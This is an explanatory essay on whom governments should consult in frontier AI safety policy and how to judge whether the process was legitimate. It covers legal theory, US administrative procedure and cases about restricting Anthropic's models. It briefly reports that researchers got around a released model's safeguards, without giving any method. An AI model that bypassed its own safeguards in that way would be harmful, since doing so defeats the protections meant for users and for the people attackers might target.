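# Who should be consulted in making frontier AI safety policy, and how to judge whether the process was legitimate

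## What consultation and procedural legitimacy mean in frontier AI policy

On June 11, 2026, the head of Amazon warned the US government that his researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an AI model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The Commerce Department had restricted the model by the next evening, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Officials therefore had only hours to decide whether to consult Anthropic, its rivals, the government's own testers, outside security experts, or nobody before acting.

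Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and frontier AI policy is whatever governments do to restrict, test, delay or promote them. Consultation means asking for a party's views while they can still change a decision. Procedural legitimacy is the legitimacy a decision gets from how officials made it, rather than from whether it was right. Both ideas are much older than AI, and much of the law and theory behind them comes from town councils, pesticide rules and the European Union. It applies fairly well to frontier AI, though officials there often have less time and more confidential information than a town council does.

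### Consultation and its neighbours

That definition depends mainly on timing. A call to a developer after the minister has signed the order only informs the developer. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, distinguishes information, which goes only from the government to the public, from consultation, which goes both ways. Under the OECD's definition, a government that consults has already defined the issue, and it owes people relevant information beforehand and an account of the outcome afterwards. The OECD also recognises a higher level, engagement, in which outsiders help to set the agenda, although officials usually keep the final decision.

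English law has a stricter test, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). A public body must consult while its proposal is at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously consider their answers. Haringey, a London borough, had to replace a benefit that helped poor households pay a local tax, and central government had cut the funding for it. The council asked residents how to spread the cut among claimants. It received 1,251 completed questionnaires but had never mentioned that it could instead raise the tax, reduce services or draw on its reserves. The court held the consultation unfair and therefore unlawful because the council had presented the main question as settled.

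Governments can easily make the same mistake with AI. If a government has already decided to test every frontier model before release and then asks developers how long the test should take, it has consulted them about the test's length but only informed them of the decision to test.

In a negotiation, unlike a consultation, each side has something the other wants. A government may want early access to a model, while the developer wants a quick release and protection for its trade secrets, so they bargain over the terms. Consent is agreement by the party the decision binds, which is required for a voluntary test but not for an export ban. Concurrence means that a decision cannot go ahead until a named agency agrees.

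US statutes contain several duties between consultation and concurrence, which Freeman and Rossi (2012) arranged on a scale. At the bottom, an agency may consult another but doesn't have to. Successively stronger duties require it to consult, to publish its reply to the advice, and to follow the advice unless it can show that doing so would conflict with its legal obligations. At the top is concurrence, where an agency needs another's agreement to act, as the Secretary of the Interior needs the Environmental Protection Agency's before issuing rules on coal mining waste. A duty can be stronger in practice than its label suggests. For instance, federal agencies need only consult the wildlife agencies about projects that might jeopardize protected species, but an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and defeat in court, so the duty works almost as a veto.

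Small differences in wording matter. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier models. It directs one agency head to decide which models the order covers "in consultation with" several other officials. On an ordinary reading, those officials can argue their case but cannot block the decision. Other clauses use "in coordination with", and the order defines neither phrase.

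### Lawful, legitimate and correct

A decision can be lawful, procedurally legitimate or correct without being either of the other two. If an official has the statutory power to block a model's export and no duty to hear anyone, and blocks it on a false tip from a rival company, the decision is lawful but neither legitimate nor correct. An agency might publish a draft limit on frontier models, listen to everyone the limit would affect and answer them carefully. If a court later finds that the legislature never gave the agency this power, and engineers find that the limit catches the wrong models, the process was legitimate but the result was unlawful and mistaken. A minister with no legal power who speaks only to a developer's competitor, then bullies the developer into withdrawing a model, may by luck remove a real danger.

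Courts make the same distinction. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held, in a passage that Freeman and Rossi quote, that the main federal law on environmental impact statements prohibits "uninformed" rather than "unwise" action. In the Haringey case, the judges did not rule that the cut itself was wrong, and they declined to order a new consultation on a scheme that had been running for two years.

One practical reason to judge process separately from outcome is that the evidence arrives sooner. Nobody may know for months whether a restricted model was dangerous, and if the restriction works, nobody may ever know. But officials have already chosen whom to consult and how to use the answers by the day they decide. The distinction also lets critics object to how a decision was made without claiming that the decision was wrong. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*,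 from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, grants that another administration might have acted the same way against Anthropic's models, and objects instead to the secrecy and the lack of any clear authority from Congress.

"Legitimacy" is ambiguous in another way. In the moral sense, a use of power is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification, whatever people think of it. In the sociologist Max Weber's sense, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe it is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Legitimacy*, 2010). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adopts the second sense for AI. On its account, legitimacy is an audience's recognition that someone holds power rightfully, and law can only make such recognition more likely.

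People can be wrong about whether a process is legitimate. Voters might cheer an order against an unpopular AI company that never got a hearing, and they might distrust a careful review because most of it was secret. A poll can measure what they believe, but it can't settle whether the company deserved a hearing. It is clearer to call the belief "public acceptance" and keep "legitimacy" for the moral quality. Acceptance still matters to policymakers, since a voluntary scheme lasts only as long as people go along with it, but it is a poor thing to aim at directly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* itself warns that the outward forms of good process become ceremony when appeals never change an outcome.

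### Input, throughput and output

Scholars of the European Union have divided legitimacy into parts that are easier to check. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and the government's responsiveness to them, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the policy works. Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this left out the stage in between, where officials turn demands into decisions. She called the quality of that stage throughput. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge it by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. They also treat legality as the basis for all four, so in their view an agency that ran a careful process without legal power would still fall short.

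Recent US policy supplies an example of each part:

- Input: Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to new models. Agencies were to design it "with AI developers", and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order mentions no other group.
- Throughput: the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the government restricted Fable 5 on verbal evidence, with no report of an evaluation led by experts. Shortly after the restriction, and before Cato wrote, a senior White House official, whom NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes, had called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.
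- Output: the voluntary framework may simply miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three ways this could happen: major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Scholars often assume that good results can make up for little participation, or that public approval can excuse poor results. Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput, the quality of the process, cannot be traded in this way. A fair and open process cannot make up for a failed policy or for the public's having had no say, yet a bad process can cast doubt on both the participation and the results. This is a position in political theory that no experiment supports, but it seems a sensible starting point for frontier AI, where officials often appeal to results that outsiders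 cannot check.

Improving one element of throughput also does not always improve the others. Schmidt and Wood warn against treating the elements as a checklist, and observe that including too many stakeholders of one kind, such as business, can do harm. A framework that every leading AI developer helped to write would look inclusive if judged by the number of participants, even if it overrepresented business.

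The three purposes the UK Supreme Court gives for consultation roughly match this scheme. Consultation tends to produce better decisions because it brings in relevant information and tests it (output). It spares people the sense of injustice of not being heard, which is mostly a matter of throughput. It also reflects what the court called "the democratic principle at the heart of our society" (input).

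### The instruments of frontier AI policy

How much outside participation a decision gets depends heavily on the legal form that the government picks for it.

A statute normally has the most procedural legitimacy, because voters choose the legislators, committees can hold public hearings, and anyone may lobby. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, while proposals in Congress to require tests before release have not become law. An agency rule comes next. Under US notice-and-comment procedure, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones. With an interim final rule, the agency issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards.

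An executive order is the president's instruction to the agencies, and outsiders ordinarily have no right to see a draft. President Trump has made much of his AI policy this way; McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* lists orders from January, July and December 2025 that came before the June 2026 order. Some outsiders are heard anyway. According to press reports cited by Just Security, cutting the planned review period from 90 days to 30 eased the industry's doubts about the June order. The public had no comparable chance to influence it.

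A company-specific directive binds one firm. One US form is the "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a company that it needs an export licence, without publishing a rule. The firm may get a chance to argue its case, but other people usually learn of the matter only after it is over, if at all. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Commerce acted against Fable 5 by letter. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

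Voluntary agreements involve the government and the companies that sign. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a federal standards agency access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. An informal request can leave even less of a record. In late June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the public knows this mainly because OpenAI chose to announce it.

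These forms overlap. The Center for American Progress argues that after the action against Anthropic no developer could treat a request as optional, and that the government's steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never enacted. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the same series of case-by-case interventions "shadow AI policy." Whether or not these steps amount to licensing, the quickest policy instruments tend to involve the fewest people. Speed matters when a released model might be helping attackers, and notice and comment can take many months. But a government can also choose a quick instrument when it has plenty of time, and then urgency does not justify consulting so few people.

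### The main US bodies

Eight bodies or officials recur in the American cases:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, leads the cyber defence of civilian federal networks.
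- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in Commerce, develops technical standards and methods of measurement.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST, tests frontier models before release with the developers' agreement, as the James Madison Institute describes.
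- The Treasury has led much of the response to AI-enabled hacking, largely because officials fear attacks on the financial system.
- The National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House.
- The White House science adviser, formally the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, is one of the officials whom the NSA must consult on covered models.

### The order of the work

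An agency should choose its standard of legitimacy before it consults anyone, or it will be tempted to pick one that its process already meets. It then checks what the law requires, which sets the minimum. It usually consults other agencies before outsiders, because those agencies may hold classified information that changes the question. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommends that consultation between agencies begin "before initial positions are locked in". The agency then chooses which outside parties to consult, collects their views and uses them. Secrecy and emergencies disrupt all of these steps, but officials can prepare for both long before a warning arrives. Finally, the agency has the process assessed, preferably by someone who did not run it.

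## Choosing a standard of legitimate process

Legal scholars and political theorists disagree about what makes an official decision legitimate. Six of their accounts bear on frontier AI policy. In these accounts, legitimacy comes from published rules, hearing the affected interests, reasons people could accept, an elected president, expertise, or mostly from results. All six sound reasonable in the abstract, so it helps to apply them to an invented case.

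Suppose a developer plans to release a new model on Monday, and the Friday before, the president orders it to wait 30 days. A statute lets the president restrict technology that threatens national security, but it doesn't mention AI models, and the government has never published a test for which models count as a threat. A cybersecurity agency and a model-testing agency both advised the delay. So did a competitor with early access to the model, whose researchers say they got past its safeguards. Nobody consulted the developer, its customers or any independent researcher. The president announces the order publicly and gives "national security" as the only reason.

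### Published rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, such as keeping his rules secret and applying them to past conduct. Fuller concluded that rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and that officials must follow them. He reasoned that people can plan their own conduct, so a government that judges them by rules they could not have known fails to treat them as responsible agents.

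On this account, officials should act only under a rule that the developer could have read beforehand, and should apply it the same way to the next developer. The 30-day order fails this standard because, although the statute gives the president power, the developer had no way to tell on Thursday that its model was over the threshold. The order could have met all eight of Fuller's requirements without the government consulting anyone, if the government had published a clear threshold in January and applied it to every developer.

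Nobody can write clear and stable rules about dangers that nobody has seen yet. A threshold for frontier models may cover the wrong ones within a year. Fuller had part of an answer to this problem, since he treated his requirements largely as an ideal that real legal systems approach by degrees. A government that can't specify the danger can also publish rules about the process: who may order a delay, on what sort of evidence, for how long, and how a developer can contest it. Developers could use such rules to plan even if they couldn't predict every order.

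### Hearing the affected interests

Richard Stewart described a second account in a 1975 article, *The Reformation of American Administrative Law*. Lawyers had once seen an agency as a transmission belt for Congress's instructions, but Congress often gives agencies broad discretion. Like a legislature, they then have to trade one group's interests against another's, so they might also earn their authority as a legislature does, by hearing everyone with a stake. Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, calls the result "a surrogate political process" inside the bureaucracy. *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, by Feinstein and Walters, quotes a federal appeals court's statement that agency decisions made this way would have legitimacy "based on the same principle as legislation".

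Officials who accept this standard must find out whose interests the decision affects, which is hard, give each a chance to be heard, and show that they considered what they heard. The 30-day order falls far short because the only outside interest officials heard from was a company that gains from the delay. It was reasonable to listen to a competitor, which may know something important, but somebody also needed to present the other side. Calling the developer would help, but it would still leave out the customers who wanted the model and the people attackers might use it against.

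Stewart himself criticized this model. He warned of the "resource and delay costs" if people actually used their broader rights to participate, and thought that competing political pressures might make decisions less impartial and rational. Officials could also hear every interest and still not know how much weight each one deserves.

Defenders reply that an agency can represent an interest without hearing from everyone who shares it. Feinstein and Walters describe public advocates, officials whose job is to speak for people who would otherwise go unheard. They give the Taxpayer Advocate at the US tax agency as an example, although it works mostly outside rulemaking. A president with a weekend to decide can't hear from a million users, but could call one advocate for them. That answers part of Stewart's worry about delay, but the official must still judge how to weigh the interests.

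### Reasons people could accept

Deliberative theorists care more about how a decision is justified than about how many people spoke. Jürgen Habermas argues in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) adds that a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to produce better decisions than chance would, and because all reasonable points of view can accept that it does. Rose-Ackerman's *Do Administrative Rulemaking Procedures Matter?* (2022) treats public consultation and reason-giving as ways to justify policy made by the executive.

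So the official has to give reasons that the developer could recognise as reasons even though it lost. Citing "national security" doesn't explain the delay. A page explaining that the model wrote working attacks on hospital systems in the testing agency's trials, and that a repair should take about four weeks, might be enough. Under Estlund's version, it also matters whether the process was likely to reach the right answer. The two agencies' agreement on the delay is less reassuring if both relied on the competitor's report, because the president then received the same evidence by three routes.

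This may be too much to expect of real governments. In *The Values of the Administrative State*, Emerson (2021) responds to a critic, Mark Seidenfeld, who thinks he is too optimistic about the public's ability to participate, officials' competence to reason about social values, and courts' capacity to check that reasoning. Rahman (2026), in *Participation and Power*, traces this argument to the 1920s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the public was too easily manipulated by mass media to govern well, and the philosopher John Dewey replied that better institutions could help the public learn.

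Walters (2022) argues that no decision in a deeply divided society will please every constituency, and he ties legitimacy to keeping conflict open rather than settling it. Habermas's test can still be met when some people reject a decision, because it depends on what they could accept. But the official has to judge what other people could accept, and may be too generous to his own reasons. Publishing those reasons and letting the losers respond would partly remedy this. It would also partly satisfy Walters, as would an order that actually lapses after 30 days, because that leaves the question open.

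### Direction by an elected president

Elena Kagan worked in the Clinton White House and later joined the US Supreme Court. Her 2001 article begins with the fact that agencies make value choices although nobody elected the officials who run them. A president, she argues, has won a national election and needs broad public support to govern. Presidential direction also shows the public who is responsible, whereas she calls the bureaucracy "the ultimate black box of government". She also argues that a single leader can act with an energy that committees lack.

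This requires a president to take public responsibility for the decision. Kagan contrasts Ronald Reagan, who usually tried to hide his staff's influence over agencies, with Bill Clinton, who issued public directives and presented the agencies' work as his own. She prefers Clinton's method, partly because a president who acts out of public view has more freedom to favour narrow interests. The 30-day order does well so far because the president signed and announced it. A private call from a White House aide asking the developer to hold back as a favour would have done much worse.

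But two limits that Kagan sets on her argument apply to the order. She sees no good reason for a president to displace purely scientific findings. She would also bar presidents from directing the use of prosecutorial authority, and she reaches broadly the same conclusion about agency adjudications, because both concern particular parties rather than general policy. An order against one named developer looks a lot like that kind of action. This seems to imply that the president may decide that dangerous models should wait 30 days, but an agency should decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

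One group of critics of the account, including the administrative law scholar Strauss, thinks that a president is only an overseer unless a statute authorises him directly. The statute in the example does, but the objection would apply to one that gave the power to the Commerce Secretary. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) warns that White House control can sideline both the agencies' expertise and the law Congress passed. Other scholars, including Peter Shane, think accountability depends on many centres of influence rather than one.

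Kagan replies to Shane that presidents will always share influence with Congress, interest groups and civil servants, and that the issue is how large the president's share should be. She admits that elections rarely prove support for particular policies, and that a single regulatory issue probably has little effect on the public's view of a president. She claims only that the president answers to the national electorate better than the alternatives do. This is a fairly good argument about who should decide, but a much weaker one for letting that person decide without hearing the developer's side, since few voters will ever punish a president for delaying one model by a month.

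### Expertise

Trained people are much more likely than others to answer some questions correctly. James Landis, who helped build the regulatory agencies of the 1930s, defended them on roughly this basis in *The Administrative Process* (1938). Under the expertise model, as Kagan summarizes it, regulation was apolitical and so needed no democratic accountability. A more modest version is only that competent, independent people should settle the technical questions and that politicians should leave their findings alone. Bruce Ackerman, whom Kagan quotes, supports this by arguing that politicians tend to care about how the facts look to the public rather than how they look after a disciplined investigation.

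Applying this account to the 30-day order requires knowing what the agencies did before they gave their advice. The order has strong support if the testing agency ran its own trials and reproduced the failure. The support is weaker if the agency's staff only spent an hour on the telephone with the competitor, because they did not use their own expertise. The competitor's researchers may be just as skilled, but they aren't independent. An official following this account would therefore record who tested what, keep every party's sales and political staff away from the testers, and report the result with its uncertainty.

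Estlund objects to rule by experts because knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to command them. Kagan makes the related point that agency experts have no special competence in value judgments. Testers can estimate how much the model would help an attacker, but their tests can't show whether that much help justifies keeping the model from everyone else for a month.

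The usual reply is that experts should find the facts and elected officials should choose how much risk to accept. This is sensible and close to Kagan's own position, but the two tasks overlap. She notes that science alone cannot tell an agency how to protect health and safety when the evidence is uncertain. The evidence on frontier models is often uncertain, and even the pass mark on a safety test reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse. Experts can at least say where they made such judgments, so that someone with a mandate can review them.

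### The sceptical view of procedure

Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, thinks that two claims American lawyers make for procedure are largely a myth: that it makes agencies legitimate, and that it stops interest groups from capturing them. By procedure he means the steps that law forces on an agency, such as comment periods, mandatory studies and review by courts. He leaves aside the checks that agencies adopt voluntarily.

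Bagley denies that agencies start with a democratic deficit that procedure has to fill, because Congress and the president created them by democratic means and Congress can abolish them. He argues that people want an agency to be capable, informed, prompt, responsive and fair, and that mandatory procedure sometimes helps with this and sometimes gets in the way. The Federal Reserve sets its main interest rate without notice and comment, yet in a 2018 survey 63% of Americans viewed it favourably and 19% unfavourably. Bagley acknowledges that popularity isn't legitimacy, but the survey does show that an agency can be popular without much procedure.

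Bagley's argument about capture is stronger. Rights open to everyone mostly benefit those who can afford to use them. He cites work by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who examined 90 federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. The more comments a rule attracted, the more likely the agency was to weaken it.

Procedure also slows the government. Seventeen years after the Supreme Court first found fault with the federal rules on which waters the Clean Water Act protects, the government still had no settled replacement, partly because of lawsuits over procedure. Because most required steps burden action rather than inaction, Bagley expects the state to respond too slowly to new risks, including artificial intelligence.

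An official persuaded by Bagley would treat each proposed procedure as a burden, and adopt it only if it does some identifiable good in that setting. This standard relies mostly on output legitimacy. He would not object to deciding the 30-day delay on a Friday, and would consider a 60-day comment period absurd. The developer's lack of a hearing would probably trouble him less than it troubles most lawyers. Bagley concedes that formal procedure may build legitimacy with individuals whose personal rights are at stake, but doubts that it does so with corporations, which mostly weigh the costs of disobeying. The competitor should still worry the official, because Bagley describes capture as giving a well-organised group's views too much weight at the public's expense, and here the president was listening to a single firm.

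The article has been influential. Ezra Klein, Jennifer Pahlka and other "abundance liberals", who want government to build more and faster, have embraced the argument, as an essay from the Niskanen Center recounts. It has also drawn several replies:

- Rahman accepts that participation can go wrong, for instance when landowners use zoning hearings to block affordable housing, but would redesign it rather than cut it. His example is the redevelopment of Oakland's Army Base from 2013. Labour, local civic groups and the developers all sat on an oversight board, which heard complaints and settled disputes while the project went ahead.
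- Feinstein and Walters tested what the public wants in experiments with 5,805 people, who rated agencies more highly when they invited participation and would accept considerable delay for it. This is evidence about public acceptance rather than legitimacy, and the two scholars say that it doesn't settle how much procedure is best.
- Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, is friendlier. She thinks that Bagley explains what the law ought to require but not where to find the law that binds agencies now, and her answer is the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how US agencies work.
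- Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, observes that the same commentators often complain both that procedure stops presidents from acting and that it fails to restrain them. For Mechanick, the right procedures already exist but are "distributed unequally".

Mechanick's point fits frontier AI rather well, since the orders and letters governments use for it already involve little procedure. Bagley, by contrast, was criticizing slow rulemaking.

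One figure Bagley cites is a reason to be cautious about applying his argument to quick, informal decisions. Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied the period before the agency published its proposals, when there was little formal procedure. Industry had 170 times as many meetings, letters and calls with the agency as public interest groups did. After publication, it submitted about 20 times as many comments. Bagley blames this partly on the courts, which discourage agencies from changing a rule much after they propose it and so push the real argument to an earlier stage. Even so, the imbalance was larger when the process was less formal. Bagley makes a good case against long comment periods in an emergency, but he gives officials little reason to think that a private conversation with one company is safer.

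### Where the verdicts agree and part

Hardly anyone would defend the whole process behind the 30-day order. The presidential account is the most favorable to it, but even Kagan's version of that account is hard to reconcile with an order against one firm. Most of the complaints concern two faults. The only outsider officials heard from was a competitor, and the president gave no real reason for the order.

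Officials could have repaired both by Monday by calling the developer on Friday evening, having the testing agency try to reproduce the failure on Saturday, and publishing a page of reasons with the order on Sunday. If the tests confirmed the danger, the deliberative and expertise accounts would then mostly support the delay, and Bagley would have little to object to because nothing important had slowed down. A follower of Fuller would still object that no rule existed beforehand, and supporters of interest representation would want to know who spoke for the customers.

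The accounts disagree more sharply if the testing agency finds the model safe and the president delays it anyway. On the expertise account, an order that rests on rejecting the tests has no basis. Kagan's argument doesn't support the president if he simply thinks the measurements are wrong. But if he accepts them and says that the public shouldn't have to bear even a small risk, he is making a value judgment, which she thinks presidents are well placed to make. A deliberative theorist might agree, provided the president admits that this is his reason.

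Or suppose the government wants a permanent rule that every model above some threshold must wait 30 days. Much of the disagreement disappears. The rule is general and can be made public in advance, which suits Fuller, and it no longer singles out one company, which suits Kagan. Officials also have time to hear many more people, though Bagley would still ask whether each extra month of hearings improved the rule. The choice of standard matters most for one-off orders, when officials also have the least time to make it.

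Most of the accounts support four demands, though for different reasons:

- Authority: the official can point to a law that permits this decision. Kagan accepts that presidential direction must stay within what Congress allows, and Bagley, for all his doubts about procedure, takes it for granted that agencies act within limits Congress sets.
- Reasons: the official states the grounds for the decision and the evidence behind them. Deliberative theorists want this for its own sake. Without it, however, voters also can't judge the president and other experts can't check the finding.
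- A hearing for those burdened: the developer gets to answer before the order takes effect, or very soon afterwards if there is truly no time. Support here is less complete, since Fuller's eight requirements don't mention a hearing and Bagley doubts its value for companies. But the developer usually knows more about its model than anyone else, so even an official who cares only about results has a reason to call.
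- A way to correct mistakes: the order expires, or the developer can have the model retested, or someone other than the original decision-maker can lift the delay. The next election comes far too late to correct a 30-day order. This demand should appeal to Bagley in particular, because a mistake that is cheap to reverse needs less procedure beforehand.

An agency could adopt these four as a minimum without deciding which theory is right, but it would still have to take a position on three points where the theories differ.

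One way the standards differ is in how widely policymakers should consult. Interest representation calls for hearing every group with a stake, while a few competent and independent people may be enough under the expertise account. Rahman would go further than either and use participation to shift influence towards people who usually have little. Bagley's evidence suggests that simply inviting more comments may shift influence away from them.

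Accounts of legitimacy also differ on what should be public. Fuller wanted public rules, Kagan wants visible presidential responsibility, and deliberative theorists want public reasons, so an official could satisfy one of them without satisfying the others. Publicity matters least on the expertise account, since a secret test can be as accurate as a published one, although outsiders then have to take its accuracy on trust.

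Disagreement over speed is probably the hardest to resolve. For Bagley, and for Kagan when she writes about energy in government, acting promptly is part of governing well. Supporters of broad participation think it justifies some delay in deciding. A decision due by Monday can't fully satisfy both views. But if officials impose a 30-day delay, they can use that time to hear from people they couldn't reach over the weekend before deciding whether to extend it.

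## Finding out what consultation the law requires

A government that wants to delay the release of dangerous models by 30 days could write a rule covering all developers, order a single developer to wait, publish guidance, issue an executive order or require an export licence. The duty to consult differs for each, so an official should work out which kind of measure is planned before deciding whom to consult.

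### Rule, order, guidance or presidential act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 divides most agency decisions into rules and orders. Roughly, a rule sets policy for the future, while an order settles a particular matter, such as whether a company gets a licence. Guidance explains how an agency reads the law or plans to use its powers, but does not bind anyone. The Act does not cover a president's own decisions.

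The distinction between rules and orders also matters under the Constitution. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to give landowners a hearing before charging them for paving their street. In 1915 it held that nobody had a right to a hearing when officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40%. A general measure affects too many people for each to have a hearing, and they can defend themselves through politics. A single developer facing an order about its own model is much more like the landowners in the 1908 case.

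The name officials give a measure doesn't determine its legal type. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military use of the company's models. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later argued that the post couldn't be a final decision because he clearly had no power to issue such a broad order. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as final anyway, because the head of the department had issued it and it took effect immediately. She compared the post to a press release about pesticide studies that counted as a binding regulation in an older case.

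A voluntary scheme isn't a rule, and needs no comment period, if a developer can decline to submit a model without consequence. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Remarks like that support the Center for American Progress's view that the framework is voluntary in name only. A court would probably still want evidence that officials had penalised a refusal.

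### Notice and comment, step by step

Suppose that Congress has given an agency power over frontier models, and the agency wants every model above some threshold to wait 30 days. That is a rule, and section 553 of the APA sets out the procedure:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It must give its legal authority and either the text of the proposal or the issues it covers. Courts have added that the agency must disclose the main technical studies it relied on, so a threshold based entirely on secret test results would be vulnerable.
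2. Anyone may send written data, views or arguments. The Act sets no minimum period, though agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days. Oral hearings are optional.
3. The agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones. It may change the rule, but if the final version isn't a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, it has to give people another chance to comment.
4. The agency publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

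In a 1978 case about nuclear power plants, the Supreme Court told judges not to add to the steps the law requires of agencies making rules. Mark and Scher (2025) worry in *Governing AI R&D* that rulemaking may still be too slow for AI. Their concern is reasonable for technical thresholds, but an agency can take comments on more lasting rules, such as who may order a delay, well before it needs those rules.

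### When an agency may skip it

Section 553 doesn't apply "to the extent that" a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Whether a rule is exempt depends on what it does, not on which department issues it. A rule on how the armed forces use AI in combat would clearly be exempt, but a rule requiring developers to test models for hacking ability before selling them to American businesses probably wouldn't be, even if the government's motive were national security. For foreign affairs, courts often ask whether public comment would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". In 2022, the US trade court refused to apply the exception to tariffs on Chinese goods, even though the tariffs were part of a dispute with China.

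The same subsection exempts government contracts. That could matter a good deal for AI, since governments can regulate developers through what they buy. But a separate procurement statute usually requires agencies to seek public comment on significant purchasing rules.

An agency may also skip comment for good cause, when comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must print this finding and its reasons in the rule. Courts read the exception narrowly and look for evidence of a specific danger. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the aviation authorities made a rule without comment that let them revoke the licences of foreign pilots who posed a security threat, and a federal appeals court accepted their reasons. In 2014 the same court rejected a claim of good cause from the communications regulator, which feared that a fund for captioned telephone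 calls would run out of money but had little evidence of when. An AI agency would have a stronger case if it relied on a reproduced test result rather than a general statement that models are improving quickly, and a weaker case if it had known about the danger for six months. Agencies that have good cause often use an interim final rule.

Finally, notice and comment doesn't apply to guidance. The agency could publish a statement recommending 30 days of testing, and nobody would have a right to comment first. The exemption no longer holds if officials then treat the statement as binding. The Environmental Protection Agency lost a case in 2000 because its staff applied a guidance document on pollution monitoring as if it were law.

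These exceptions remove only the comment period. An agency that validly skips it still needs authority from Congress, and a court can still ask whether its reasons make sense.

### Orders against one company

When an agency issues an order, the Administrative Procedure Act requires a trial-like hearing only if another statute calls for one. Otherwise, the agency has to do little more than briefly explain its decision when it denies a request. Stronger duties usually come from the statute that authorises the order and from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process.

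In 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of Chinese military companies, which shut it out of some government contracts. The statute didn't require the department to hear from Hesai first. In *Hesai Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, held that the Constitution required the department to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making the listing final.

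The government replied that the list protects national security, and that a company with advance warning might hide its ties to a foreign state. Garcia accepted that a specific need like this could justify hearing from the company afterwards. But the department hadn't explained how that danger applied to a publicly traded company that was already on the list. Hesai also didn't have to prove that its reply would have changed the result.

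Nine days later the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the same principle to Anthropic. The Defense Department had formally designated the company a supply chain risk based on a four-page memorandum. The main risk described in it was that Anthropic might switch off or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only after it sued. It then produced undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government dropped the point. The department could have corrected the most important factual mistake in the file by calling Anthropic before making the designation.

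The department had also skipped steps that its own rules required. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the under secretary for research, who was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth was required to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he sent six identical notices that discussed none. The judge refused to treat these errors as harmless, so in this setting an outsider could enforce even a duty to consult colleagues inside the department.

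But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the second statute defines supply chain risk more broadly, and Hegseth had formally found an "urgent national security interest" in acting at once. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court also rejected the due process claim and that Anthropic has challenged the ruling. Earlier in the case, the court had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

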